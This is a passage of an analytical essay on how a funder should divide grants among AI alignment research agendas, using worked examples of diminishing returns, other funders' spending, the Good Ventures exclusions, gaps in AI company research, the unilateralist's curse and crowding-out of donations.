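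Xing and colleagues also give a quicker method for a spreadsheet. The funder first assumes that every framing gets a grant. The combined budget is 120, so the ideal totals are 60, 36 and 24, which would require grants of −20, 21 and 19. A grant can't be negative, so the funder drops interpretability and divides the remaining combined budget of 40 (15 + 5 + 20) between the other two framings in the ratio 3 to 2. With more framings, the funder repeats this until no grant is negative.

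The next table compares the increase in V from several ways of spending the same 20, to show how much smaller the increase is under a worse division.

| Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations | Gain, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 11 | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 96% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 86% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 74% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

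Ignoring the other funders loses a quarter of the achievable good, and backing only the favourite framing loses 70%. But a rough division between the two neglected framings does almost as well as the exact one. This is reassuring, because Oᵢ is a forecast, and forecasts of giving can be badly wrong even within a year. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended about $63 million. If others in the example unexpectedly gave agent foundations 15 instead of 5, the ideal grants would have been 15 to scalable oversight and 5 to agent foundations. The original grants of 9 and 11 would still achieve about 95% of the best possible gain.

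### Whether returns are logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives the best general argument that benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending. It describes a field of many unrelated problems, some a thousand times harder than others, with about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty and no tendency for the hard ones to matter more. Solving all the problems that cost around $10 million each then does about as much good as solving all those that cost around $1 million each, but takes ten times the money. Each doubling of total spending therefore adds about the same benefit. This holds roughly whether researchers pick the best problems first or work on all of them at once without knowing which are easy.

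Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and that one discovery far bigger than the rest would make returns jump. The failure near the beginning matters for alignment because some agendas have almost no money, and a logarithm makes the marginal value of funding infinite when a framing has none. If a fourth framing in the example had a weight of only 0.01 and no funding, the rule would give it about $0.8 million. If the funder instead treated it as already having $1 million, its marginal value would be 0.01, below the 0.0125 available elsewhere, and it would get nothing. Neither answer is very reliable, so for a very small framing it is better to look at the actual projects available.

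Returns can also rise before they diminish. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the chance that advanced AI goes well as an S-shaped function of how prepared people are, so money does little until preparation reaches the steep middle of the curve. Suppose agent foundations produced nothing unless total spending on it reached 18. The recommended grant of 11 would bring the total to only 16 and be wasted. The funder would have to choose between giving at least 13 and giving nothing, and portion-by-portion allocation would not find the right choice.

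### When the favourite should still get money

With logarithmic returns, the funder should add to its favourite framing only if that framing's weight exceeds the share of the combined budget, including the funder's own money, that others have already put into it. This assumes that others haven't overfunded the remaining framings as well. In the example, others have put 80 of the 120 into interpretability, so its weight must be above two thirds. At a weight of 0.75, with the remaining weight still divided 3 to 2, the funder should give 10 to interpretability, 3 to scalable oversight and 7 to agent foundations. Above about 0.89, it should give all 20 to interpretability.

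A larger budget has a similar effect. A funder with the original weights and more than $60 million would start to fund its favourite, because it could fill the other gaps and have money left. With $100 million, it would give $20 million, $45 million and $35 million. So two funders with identical opinions can correctly make very different grants if one has five times the other's budget.

The best allocation also depends on curvature, which is how fast marginal value falls as spending rises. The next table changes only the curvature and keeps the original weights. The 38% row corresponds to Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does about twice the good.

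| Fall in marginal value when spending doubles | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| 50% (logarithmic) | 0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 38% | 0 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| 29% | 0 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| 21% | 13.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |

Interpretability, the favourite, gets money only if doubling the spending on it lowers its marginal value by less than about 28%, which would be an unusually small fall. One of Cotton-Barratt's simulations comes close, at about 29%, but it models a field that has solved more than half of its problems and is running out of new ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that many real fields are like this, since work on a subject tends to raise more questions than it settles. Alignment certainly isn't like this. With the weights and spending in this example, interpretability therefore gets nothing at any plausible rate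 of diminishing returns, but the split between the other two framings depends considerably on that rate.

### Alice's stocks and bonds

*Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, by Simnegar, illustrates the same result with an investment puzzle. Alice is one of ten managers who each invest $1 million and share the profits or losses equally. She thinks the best portfolio is 70% stocks and 30% bonds, but the other nine tell her they are buying only stocks. Alice should put her whole million into bonds, even though she prefers stocks, because this makes the combined portfolio 90% stocks and 10% bonds, which is as close to her ideal as she can bring it.

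In the terms of the model, others have spent 9 on Alice's favourite when her ideal total is 7. Her best allocation depends on the size of the group as well as her preferences. With only two other managers, her ideal for the combined $3 million would be $2.1 million in stocks, so she would add $100,000 to the others' $2 million and put the rest of her money in bonds.

Simnegar applies the idea to charity. According to figures from November 2023, donors in the effective altruism movement gave 70.4% of their money to global health, 16.2% to work on the long-term future and 5.5% to animal welfare. Simnegar would give the largest share of the movement's money to the long-term future but thinks animal welfare is further below its ideal share, and so donates only to animal welfare. An imaginary donor, Bob, wants 70% to go to the long-term future and 30% to global health. The long-term future is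 both Bob's top priority and the cause furthest below his ideal share, so he should give it his whole donation.

The rule requires only a concave f, so it still applies if, as one commenter objected, Alice holds bonds for safety and donors have no such motive. Other commenters asked whether Alice should defer to nine colleagues who disagree with her, and whether it is fair to cancel out their choices. Those questions are about how funders should treat each other and can't be answered with arithmetic.

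### What to count as others' spending

Simnegar's figures are percentages, but one commenter rightly replied that a donor who wants to do the most good should look at absolute sums. If others spent ten times as much as in the worked example (800, 150 and 50), the percentages would stay the same, but all of the funder's 20 should go to agent foundations, because 20 is too little to bring the return on further spending there down to that of the next framing. If others spent a tenth as much as in the worked example, the grants would be 7, 7.5 and 5.5, and the favourite framing would receive money again. A percentage target is therefore useful only to a funder who controls a large part of the total.

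Using absolute sums also reveals limits on how much money a framing can use. If agent foundations has only enough capable researchers to use another $4 million, the funder gives it $4 million and scalable oversight $16 million, and interpretability still gets nothing.

Whose spending to count is less obvious. A commenter on Simnegar's post gave the example of projects to safeguard democracy, which look almost unfunded if you count only effective altruist donors but well funded if you count everyone. The choice can matter as much within alignment. Suppose $50 million of the $80 million that others spend on interpretability goes to research teams inside AI companies. A funder that leaves out the companies' spending counts $30 million, $15 million and $5 million for the three areas, and so gives them $5 million, $6 million and $9 million. If it includes the companies, it gives $0, $9 million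 and $11 million.

Company research is probably neither worthless to everyone else, as leaving it out would imply, nor a perfect substitute for outside research, as counting it in full would imply. It is better to count each company dollar as some fraction θ of an outside dollar, which makes others' effective spending on interpretability 30 + 50θ. Interpretability, the favourite, gets money only if this total is below 40, so θ must be below 0.2. If θ is 0.1, the grants are 2.5, 7.5 and 10. If θ is 0.5, the grants are the same as if it were 1. In this example, the funder therefore mainly needs to decide whether θ is above or below 0.2.

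Several things lower θ. A company can keep its results private, choose problems because they affect its products, or do work that nobody else can reproduce without access to its models. Its safety research also has to compete for computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides a fixed stock of computing among customers, safety research and research on making its systems more capable. In some conditions, the modeled company gives up the least by taking extra computing for safety from customers. In others, it can give up just as little by taking it from capability research.

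When a company takes resources for safety work from capability research, new capabilities arrive later and safety knowledge has more time to build up. Taking those resources from customers doesn't change when capabilities arrive. An outside grant can't cause this delay either, so a dollar of some company spending could be worth more than an outside dollar, which would put θ above one.

Company money should have a θ near one when outsiders decide how to spend it. UK AISI, for example, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers of its Alignment Project, and a foundation could have made many of the same grants. A funder who discounts all company money will underestimate how much funding those researchers have.

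Money from other funders can also do harm, because alignment research can help make AI more capable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that foundations, governments and companies all finance the field without a common test of how much each project adds to capabilities, and that no accepted test exists for interpretability. Under logarithmic returns, the allocation would stay the same if this side effect made every dollar in a framing a fifth less useful, regardless of who gave it. A fixed harm per dollar would change the allocation, because the funder has to subtract that harm from the marginal value. In the worked example, a harm of 0.0025 for each $1 million spent on scalable oversight would move about $2 million of the funder's money to agent foundations.

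Finally, the funder's own dollars may do less good than other funders' dollars. A large foundation can consult experts for months and guarantee a project's costs for years. A small donor who tries to fill a gap may be unable to judge the opportunities left there. Commenters suggested that such a donor add to grants the large funder has already made. This makes use of the large funder's research, but it helps only if the large funder doesn't reduce its own grant in response.

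### Funders that want to make the difference themselves

The model assumes that the funder doesn't care whose money does the good, but many donors do. Simnegar admits to wanting to have personally made a difference, and a commenter argued that anyone who feels this way should diversify their own giving. The commenter thought it would be odd to worry that the whole movement might achieve nothing without also worrying that one's own donations might.

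The concern is real in the worked example. If exactly one framing is right and the weights are the probabilities, a funder that gives 0, 9 and 11 has a 50% chance of spending nothing on the right one. Dividing the money 10, 6 and 4 removes that possibility but reduces the good the funder could do by about a quarter. A grant of 2 to interpretability also removes it and reduces the good by only 4%. A foundation whose trustees want a stake in the framing they believe in can therefore have one with little loss, provided they accept a small stake. The larger loss comes from making the size of each grant reflect how much the funder believes in the framing.

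### Money that may arrive later

Others' spending next year also affects what a funder should do now. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, December 2025), written when Anthropic was still a private company, imagines a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% or next year's by 1%. As with framings, the money should go to the year with the lowest total.

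Kaufman's later money was only likely, so it helps to include its probability in the calculation. This version assumes logarithmic returns, no interest, and funding that stays at $1 million if the new money doesn't arrive. The donor should then give the full $200,000 now if the chance of the tenfold increase is above about 19%. If the chance is zero, the donor should give half in each year.

The threshold is low because spending money early loses little if funding stays the same next year. A fall in funding is a more serious risk. If there is a 50% chance of the increase but also more than about a 28% chance that other donors' giving halves, the donor should save some money for next year. A dollar would be worth twice as much after such a fall as it is now, which outweighs a substantial chance of an increase. In alignment, the chances of an increase and a fall are linked because both depend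 on the price of AI shares.

Forecasts of this money have a mixed record. One commenter on Kaufman's post gave Anthropic a 30% chance of listing its shares by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so. It listed within a year. Others doubted that people who became rich would still want to give, and it is still unclear whether they will. *Predictable updating about funding in EA*, from June 2026, gives higher odds to effective altruist causes receiving over eight times their 2025 funding in 2028 than to their receiving less than twice as much. This is a personal guess about all such causes together, so it is weak evidence of how much any single alignment framing will get.

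Where the new money goes matters as much as how much there is. *Possible Anthropic billionaires* warns that donors from one company may have similar opinions, and a commenter on Kaufman's post expected a lot of new money for interpretability and none for campaigns to pause AI. If the new donors in the worked example choose interpretability, the funder's grants today don't change, because it was giving interpretability nothing. But suppose they may put $40 million into scalable oversight next year, and that a dollar does as much good next year as it does now.

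| Chance that the $40 million arrives | Scalable oversight today | Agent foundations today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 25% | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 20.0 |

The funder gives scalable oversight nothing once the chance that other donors will fund it passes about 83%. At lower odds, the funder reduces the grant but doesn't end it, because scalable oversight would be badly short of money if everyone left it to donors who never appeared.

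However, a dollar doesn't always do as much good in one year as in the other. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, distinguishes work worth more if done early from work that can wait. Choosing a field's direction and helping the field grow should happen early. Research in which each step depends on the last also has to start early, because extra people can't shorten it much. Work on the details of particular systems is often better left until those systems exist.

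Training researchers and starting organisations are the clearest cases of spending that later money can't replace. A donor who arrives in 2028 with $50 million can't hire a research director with three years' experience of running a team unless somebody gave that person a team to run in 2025. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, says in an Associated Press story that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". *Preparing for a Flush Future* recommends founding organisations and testing projects that could absorb large sums later. It also notes that Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only to the kind of charities that can do little lobbying, so political work may stay short of money even if research doesn't.

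How much of the budget should go to training depends on how likely new money is, because trained people are of limited use if nobody can pay them. Suppose research done today has a weight of 1, and training has a weight of 0.5 if no new money comes and 2 if it does. With logarithmic returns to both, training should get a third of the budget if new money is certain not to come, 56% if the odds are even, and two thirds if it is certain to come. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general: training's share rises with the probability of new money, and is above zero even when that probability is zero. A sceptic and an optimist about Anthropic's donors can therefore agree on a good part of the budget.

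The larger funders may already have acted on this reasoning. Cook and Corlouer concluded in 2022 that funders of work on AI risk should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% if very capable AI was likely to arrive soon. At the time, those funders were spending at most 3%. The model treats all funders as one, and its result depends on guesses about growth and diminishing returns. If donors' capital grew more slowly, the best spending rate was lower, but still above the actual rate. A commenter on Kaufman's post objected that big funders should themselves move money between years until a dollar does equal good in each. Coefficient Giving's rapid expansion in 2026 has probably closed some of the gap Kaufman saw, so the case for a small donor to hurry is weaker than it was in December 2025.

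Other funders also support new organisations. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 for people who want to found AI safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 for an untested idea to more than $200 million for a group ready to expand. A smaller funder should therefore treat training and new organisations like any other line in the table, subtracting what Tailwind and similar programmes will pay for and looking for framings that nobody is yet training researchers to work on.

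## Finding out why an agenda lacks money

The gap calculation takes other funders' spending as given, but low spending can also be evidence about the value of the work. In the worked example, others gave agent foundations $5 million and the funder responded with $11 million. If the funder then learned that the others had studied the agenda and thought little of it, it might reasonably halve the weight it gives agent foundations, which would cut the right grant to about $5 million. If the others had never looked at the agenda, the right grant would still be $11 million.

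Most gaps have one of six causes, or several at once.

| Why the money is missing | How to recognise it | Whether to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Other funders examined the work and rejected it | They can say what they assessed and what put them off, and people who used to do the work have left it | Only with an answer to their objection |
| A funder's reputation or politics rules it out | Groups that share only a subject or an association lose support together, and the funder's advisers suggest the work to other donors | Usually, if the risk falls on that funder alone |
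| Nobody has had time to assess it | Applications wait for months, or a programme closes to new ones | Yes, but someone still has to assess it |
| No team exists to do it | Funders advertise for proposals and get few good ones | Only after finding someone to lead the work |
| It doesn't serve a company's products | Companies publish little on it, and it wouldn't make their models more useful | Often, if outsiders can do it without company data |
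| The grantee wants a second funder | It has one large funder and limits that funder's share | Yes, up to the limit |

### Rejected, or never assessed

Outsiders can learn little from a refusal. In late 2024 a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote that most outside guesses about why it had declined something were wrong. It often turned down work it thought good because another funder suited the work better or other things came first that quarter. A former Coefficient grantmaker regularly saw proposals that might well have met the bar rejected or left in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them. An applicant can't tell that kind of refusal from one based on the quality of the work.

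The same person estimated in March 2026, quickly and with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If funders give away the roughly $1.8 billion expected this year, that is $30 million to $60 million per full-time person. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who hires AI grantmakers at Coefficient, wrote that a new one would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. He added that when a position goes unfilled, the money usually stays unspent for another year. Coefficient had also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time recruiting people to start new projects. Some groups without Coefficient money may therefore have had nowhere to apply.

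The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, found this shortage puzzling. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. Palisade, Apollo and METR study the behaviour of AI models, MATS runs a training programme, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

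Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient rates well can stay short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient's current bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more. Coefficient funded it not long ago and can't recheck every grantee every few months.
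- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, and no one is free to investigate.

Sometimes, he added, the gap has already closed, because Coefficient has just approved a large grant and the news hasn't spread.

Of these reasons, only falling below the bar reflects a judgement of the work, and a funder with worse alternatives may still have reason to support it. Coefficient can't by itself close a gap that comes from wanting more funders. It may well close the gaps left by the two kinds of delay later, so a donor who fills one now is partly paying for the work to happen sooner.

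Muehlhauser's answer to the puzzle was that most of his new hires' time would go into working out what a field lacks and finding someone to build it, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. That explains why Coefficient needs permanent staff, but it doesn't quite explain the queue of good organisations awaiting renewal, since temporary grantmakers could handle renewals. He did say that he knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees that made him less keen on them. Outsiders can't see that sort of information, so a funder has good reason to ask for it before giving, or to agree with other funders to share it.

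### Areas that Good Ventures ruled out

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas of work, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

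Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. It said it would set a higher bar for grants that needed the limited attention of Good Ventures' leaders, and that it expected the opportunities left for other funders to look stronger as a result. For example, its staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

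Five months later, Tremlett (2024) pointed out in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that neither organisation had published a list of the areas affected. Donors had to infer them from what grantees chose to reveal. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, had lost funding himself. He argued that Good Ventures was blacklisting certain methods, associations and conclusions more than it was narrowing its priorities. He listed about a dozen groups that he believed could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy, and claimed that the funder would not support policy work even slightly to the right of centre.

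Habryka labelled this account as partly speculation, and it was right that there were restrictions but overstated them. Open Philanthropy later confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. Habryka had also guessed, with stated uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get funding, but Coefficient has since approved more than $70 million for it. Even a well-connected grantee can be wrong about why funding has stopped or how long it will be unavailable.

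Dustin Moskovitz replied to many of the critics himself. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence limited him more than money did, and that "PR risk" was too narrow a name for the problem. Good Ventures had cut areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". He wanted a more diverse group of funders to share these burdens as well as the spending. He said he would much prefer someone who felt strongly about insect welfare to take the lead on it, and he hoped for a digital minds funder who would also take on the intellectual and public side of the work.

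A donor considering one of these areas can therefore expect Moskovitz to welcome the help. But "low conviction" is a kind of judgement, so the withdrawal is still weak evidence against the work. Another donor's money also doesn't remove a reputational risk that falls on the whole field. One critic thought smaller funders might be less careful about this risk than Good Ventures. Moskovitz replied that spreading such risks across funders reduces some of them, some of the time.

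Other funders replaced only some of the lost money. The Navigation Fund covered Wild Animal Initiative's gap through 2026 and supported insect welfare work at the research group Rethink Priorities, but Rethink Priorities found no long-term replacement for its lost funding on digital minds. In AI safety, the 2024 guide for donors estimated that excluded groups could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money. These groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round, even though that fund gave out $19 million against a target of $5–15 million. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. A funder who builds a programme around another funder's exclusions should check every year that they still apply.

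Exclusion can also leave a field with nobody to fund. Open Philanthropy said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative AI policy groups, but that years of searching had turned up few that met its bar. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy didn't know the people who could do such work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. Both accounts can be true, because people seldom start organisations they expect the main funder to refuse. Coefficient now has dozens of projects in mind that need founders, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. A donor who wants to fill such gaps has no existing organisation to fund, and has to recruit a founder first.

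### What AI companies leave out

Companies have their own reasons to neglect an agenda. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted the 80 papers into eleven categories. Better use of human feedback (which includes scalable oversight) had 31 papers, interpretability 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. Five categories shared the other 11 papers. Multi-agent safety and the control of AI systems that may be misaligned had none.

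Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of work would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected three agendas to stay neglected for these reasons. *Model organisms* are simple models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Such work could alarm the public, encourage regulation and make a company liable for dangers it had demonstrated. Multi-agent safety concerns harm from several AI systems interacting, where it is hard to tell which developer is to blame. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations, looks for alternatives to current methods, so it does little for current products.

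The forecast has already been wrong in one case. Anthropic's alignment blog has since published several pieces on deliberately misaligned models. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. The blog is separate from Anthropic's main research page, and a tally of the main page alone showed safety's share of the company's output falling. DeepMind also had some papers relevant to multi-agent safety that the search missed, either because their first authors worked elsewhere or because their titles lacked the right words.

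Research that AI companies neglect may still have other funders. The British government's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, for example, funds the part of safety by design that seeks mathematical guarantees. Agent foundations has no comparable funder, but only partly because it lacks commercial appeal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of its main proponents, moved away from this work because it no longer expected significant results in time. Anyone who wants to fund agent foundations needs to answer that objection, for example by arguing that advanced AI will take longer to arrive than the institute expects or that the research will now go faster.

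*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The study used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on these topics from 9,439 on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies contributed 383 of them and the universities 795. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. A keyword search found that only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

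Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the figure for universities was only 6%. A shortage of data probably explains much of this, since only the companies can see how people use their models and where the models fail. Money alone would not fix that shortage. A funder would first have to get access to the data, or pay for research that does not need it.

Universities haven't taken up the agendas that companies neglect either, at least judging by the main conferences. Of 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, 657 were about interpretability, 45 about multi-agent safety, 27 about agent foundations and 5 about model organisms. Much safety research never goes to a conference, so these counts are more reliable as a sign of a large imbalance than as a measure of its size.

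### Are outside grants worth two to five times as much?

In a call for more funders published on 2 October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point outside donors to grants it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It published no calculation for this estimate but gave four reasons: Good Ventures passes up some excellent grants, many organisations need a mix of funders, a field with one dominant funder has blind spots, and AI safety as a whole is short of money.

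The general shortage can't support the multiple, because it makes Good Ventures' own marginal dollar more valuable too. Coefficient does have blind spots, and admits that it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. But blind spots can't support the multiple either, because Coefficient can't recommend grants that it has failed to notice. The multiple therefore has to depend on the grants that Good Ventures won't make and on grantees' need for other funders.

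Some of those grantees limit the share of their income that comes from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on a marginal grant elsewhere, so the match adds only the difference in value between the two grants. Suppose a dollar at the grantee does *v* times as much good as a dollar of that marginal grant. Measured in dollars of the marginal grant, the outside dollar is then worth *v* directly, and moving Good Ventures' dollar adds *v* − 1, for a total of 2*v* − 1. If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. The total is in the range of 2 to 5 only if *v* is between 1.5 and 3.

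Grants that Good Ventures has ruled out get no match, so their multiple is just *v*. The only other estimate is the donor guide's bar of 1.5 to 3 times for excluded groups, which was one person's impression of one grant round. Coefficient knows the available grants better than anyone, but it was also trying to attract donors. Its figure covers grants that it recommends, so a donor who chooses alone, and half as well, would lose the whole advantage at the lower end of its range. Since 2025, Good Ventures has also increased its giving greatly, which should lower the value of its marginal dollar, while Longview and others have grown and may have taken the best of what it left. A multiple of about 2 seems a reasonable starting point for a grant that Coefficient rates highly but can't make. Other gaps should get no bonus until someone has investigated them.

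### When one mistaken funder is enough

Some projects would do harm, for example by speeding up AI capabilities or publishing a dangerous method. Suppose ten funders consider such a project and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten see the problem is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. With five funders it is about 41%, and with twenty it is about 88%.

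Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If *N* funders each independently have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if no funder is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic funder decides for everyone, and the highest of many honest estimates is usually too high.

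Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it. First, funders can share their data and reasoning before they decide, although they may still disagree afterwards. Second, each can discount its own estimate, as a careful bidder does at an auction, by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else thought less of it. In their example, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two possible actors and to 1 with four. Third, funders can keep their opinions but defer in what they do, for example by following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or acting only if they think a majority would agree.

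Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom a majority would have stopped. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection still applies to alignment funding. The next table keeps the harmful project and adds a good but unusual one, which each of the ten funders has only a 30% chance of recognising as good.

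| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

A majority vote would stop nearly every unusual agenda. Asking for one other independent approval removes more than half the risk and keeps most of the good projects. Even this second approval is unnecessary when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, as it is for most alignment research.

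The reason for the gap also affects how much a funder should trust its own judgment. Suppose a funder starts with even odds that a project is good or harmful, studies it and decides that it is good. With the figures above, it should be 75% confident in that conclusion if nobody else has looked. If nine others looked independently and declined, its confidence should fall to about 24%. If those nine all followed one adviser, their refusals count as one, and its confidence should be about 70%.

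### Questions to ask before filling a gap

1. Which funders has the applicant approached, and will it let you talk to them?
2. Did anyone study the proposal, or did it go unread? How many of the refusals came from the same adviser?
3. If a funder ruled the work out for its reputation, who would suffer if the fears came true? Does that funder mind if you step in?
4. Has anyone approved a large grant for this work in the past few months?
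5. Who would do the work, and do they already have the models and data they need?
6. If companies publish nothing on the subject, do their researchers say that the work is going on privately?
7. Does the grantee limit any one funder's share, and how much more can it accept before it reaches that limit?
8. If the people who refused were right, would you lose only the money? If the project could do harm, which funder outside your usual circle can give a second opinion?

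## Estimating how other funders will react to a grant

The best allocation in the worked example assumed that other funders would keep to their plans. A grant may change those plans, and then its value changes too. Let *c* be the amount that other funders withdraw from a framing for each dollar the funder adds to it. A dollar is then worth

(1 − *c*) × (marginal value of the framing that receives it) + *c* × (marginal value of wherever the others' money goes)

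Under the best plan, another $1 million was worth 0.0125 in agent foundations and 0.00625 in interpretability. Suppose that for each dollar the funder gives to agent foundations, others move 50 cents of their own from there to interpretability. The $1 million is then worth 0.5 × 0.0125 + 0.5 × 0.00625, or about 0.0094, a quarter less than if others had not reacted. If they move a full dollar (*c* = 1), the funder is in effect paying for interpretability, which it had decided not to fund. If *c* is negative, the grant crowds in money from others. For example, if they move 30 cents per dollar from interpretability to agent foundations, the $1 million is worth about 0.0144.

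Where the displaced money goes matters as much as how much is displaced. If it went to scalable oversight, which also had a marginal value of 0.0125, the reaction would not reduce the grant's value. If it left the field, the dollar would be worth only 0.00625.

The formula applies to small additions. For a large grant, the funder should recalculate the totals, because others can't withdraw more than they were going to give. They planned to spend only $5 million on agent foundations, so the funder's $11 million can displace at most $5 million. The next table shows the effect of strong reactions if all the displaced money goes to interpretability. Each set of three numbers gives the millions of dollars for interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations, in that order.

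| How others react | Totals if the funder still gives 0, 9, 11 | Share of the original gain | Best grants if it foresees the reaction | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 80, 24, 16 | 100% | 0, 9, 11 | 100% |
| They abandon agent foundations | 85, 24, 11 | 88% | 0, 6, 14 | 90% |
| They also offset every dollar given to scalable oversight | 94, 15, 11 | 64% | 0, 0, 20 | 82% |

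If other funders respond to a grant by cutting their own spending, the damage is limited in a neglected framing, because they spend little there. If they leave it entirely, the funder should give it more, since it then has less money and no other funders remain to react. The risk is larger in scalable oversight, where others spend enough that their cuts could offset the whole grant.

### Why gifts offset each other in theory

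In the standard economic model, each person divides their wealth between private consumption and a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. They care about the total amount of the good, but not who provides it. The main result is that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply unchanged, as long as nobody starts or stops contributing. Warr proved this in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it in 1986 (reviewed in Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, 2020).

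This is because the total a contributor wants depends on the sum of their own wealth and everyone else's gifts. Suppose a government taxes a donor $100 and gives the money to a charity the donor already supports. The donor has $100 less and others have given $100 more, so the sum is the same. The donor therefore wants the same total as before and gets it by giving $100 less, so *c* is exactly 1 here.

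A grant from a new funder doesn't come out of the other funders' budgets, so they can react as if those budgets had grown by the amount of the grant. Suppose a foundation shares the weights in the worked example, supports all three framings and faces logarithmic returns. It would put 20 cents of an extra dollar into agent foundations. If someone else gives agent foundations a dollar, it withdraws 80 cents, moving 50 to interpretability and 30 to scalable oversight. So *c* is 0.8, but a new funder with the same opinions loses nothing, because the foundation has already divided its money so that an extra dollar is equally valuable in all three framings. Offsetting makes a grant less valuable to the new funder when the two disagree about where the money should go.

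Offsetting can also spread through a chain of funders. Faias and colleagues describe a case with two public goods and three contributors, in which only the second contributes to both. If income moves from the first contributor to the third, the second shifts money between the goods until both totals return to their original levels. A single fund with a broad programme could link narrower alignment funders in the same way. The resulting totals may still be poor. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, find that voluntary giving typically produces too few public goods and the wrong mix of them.

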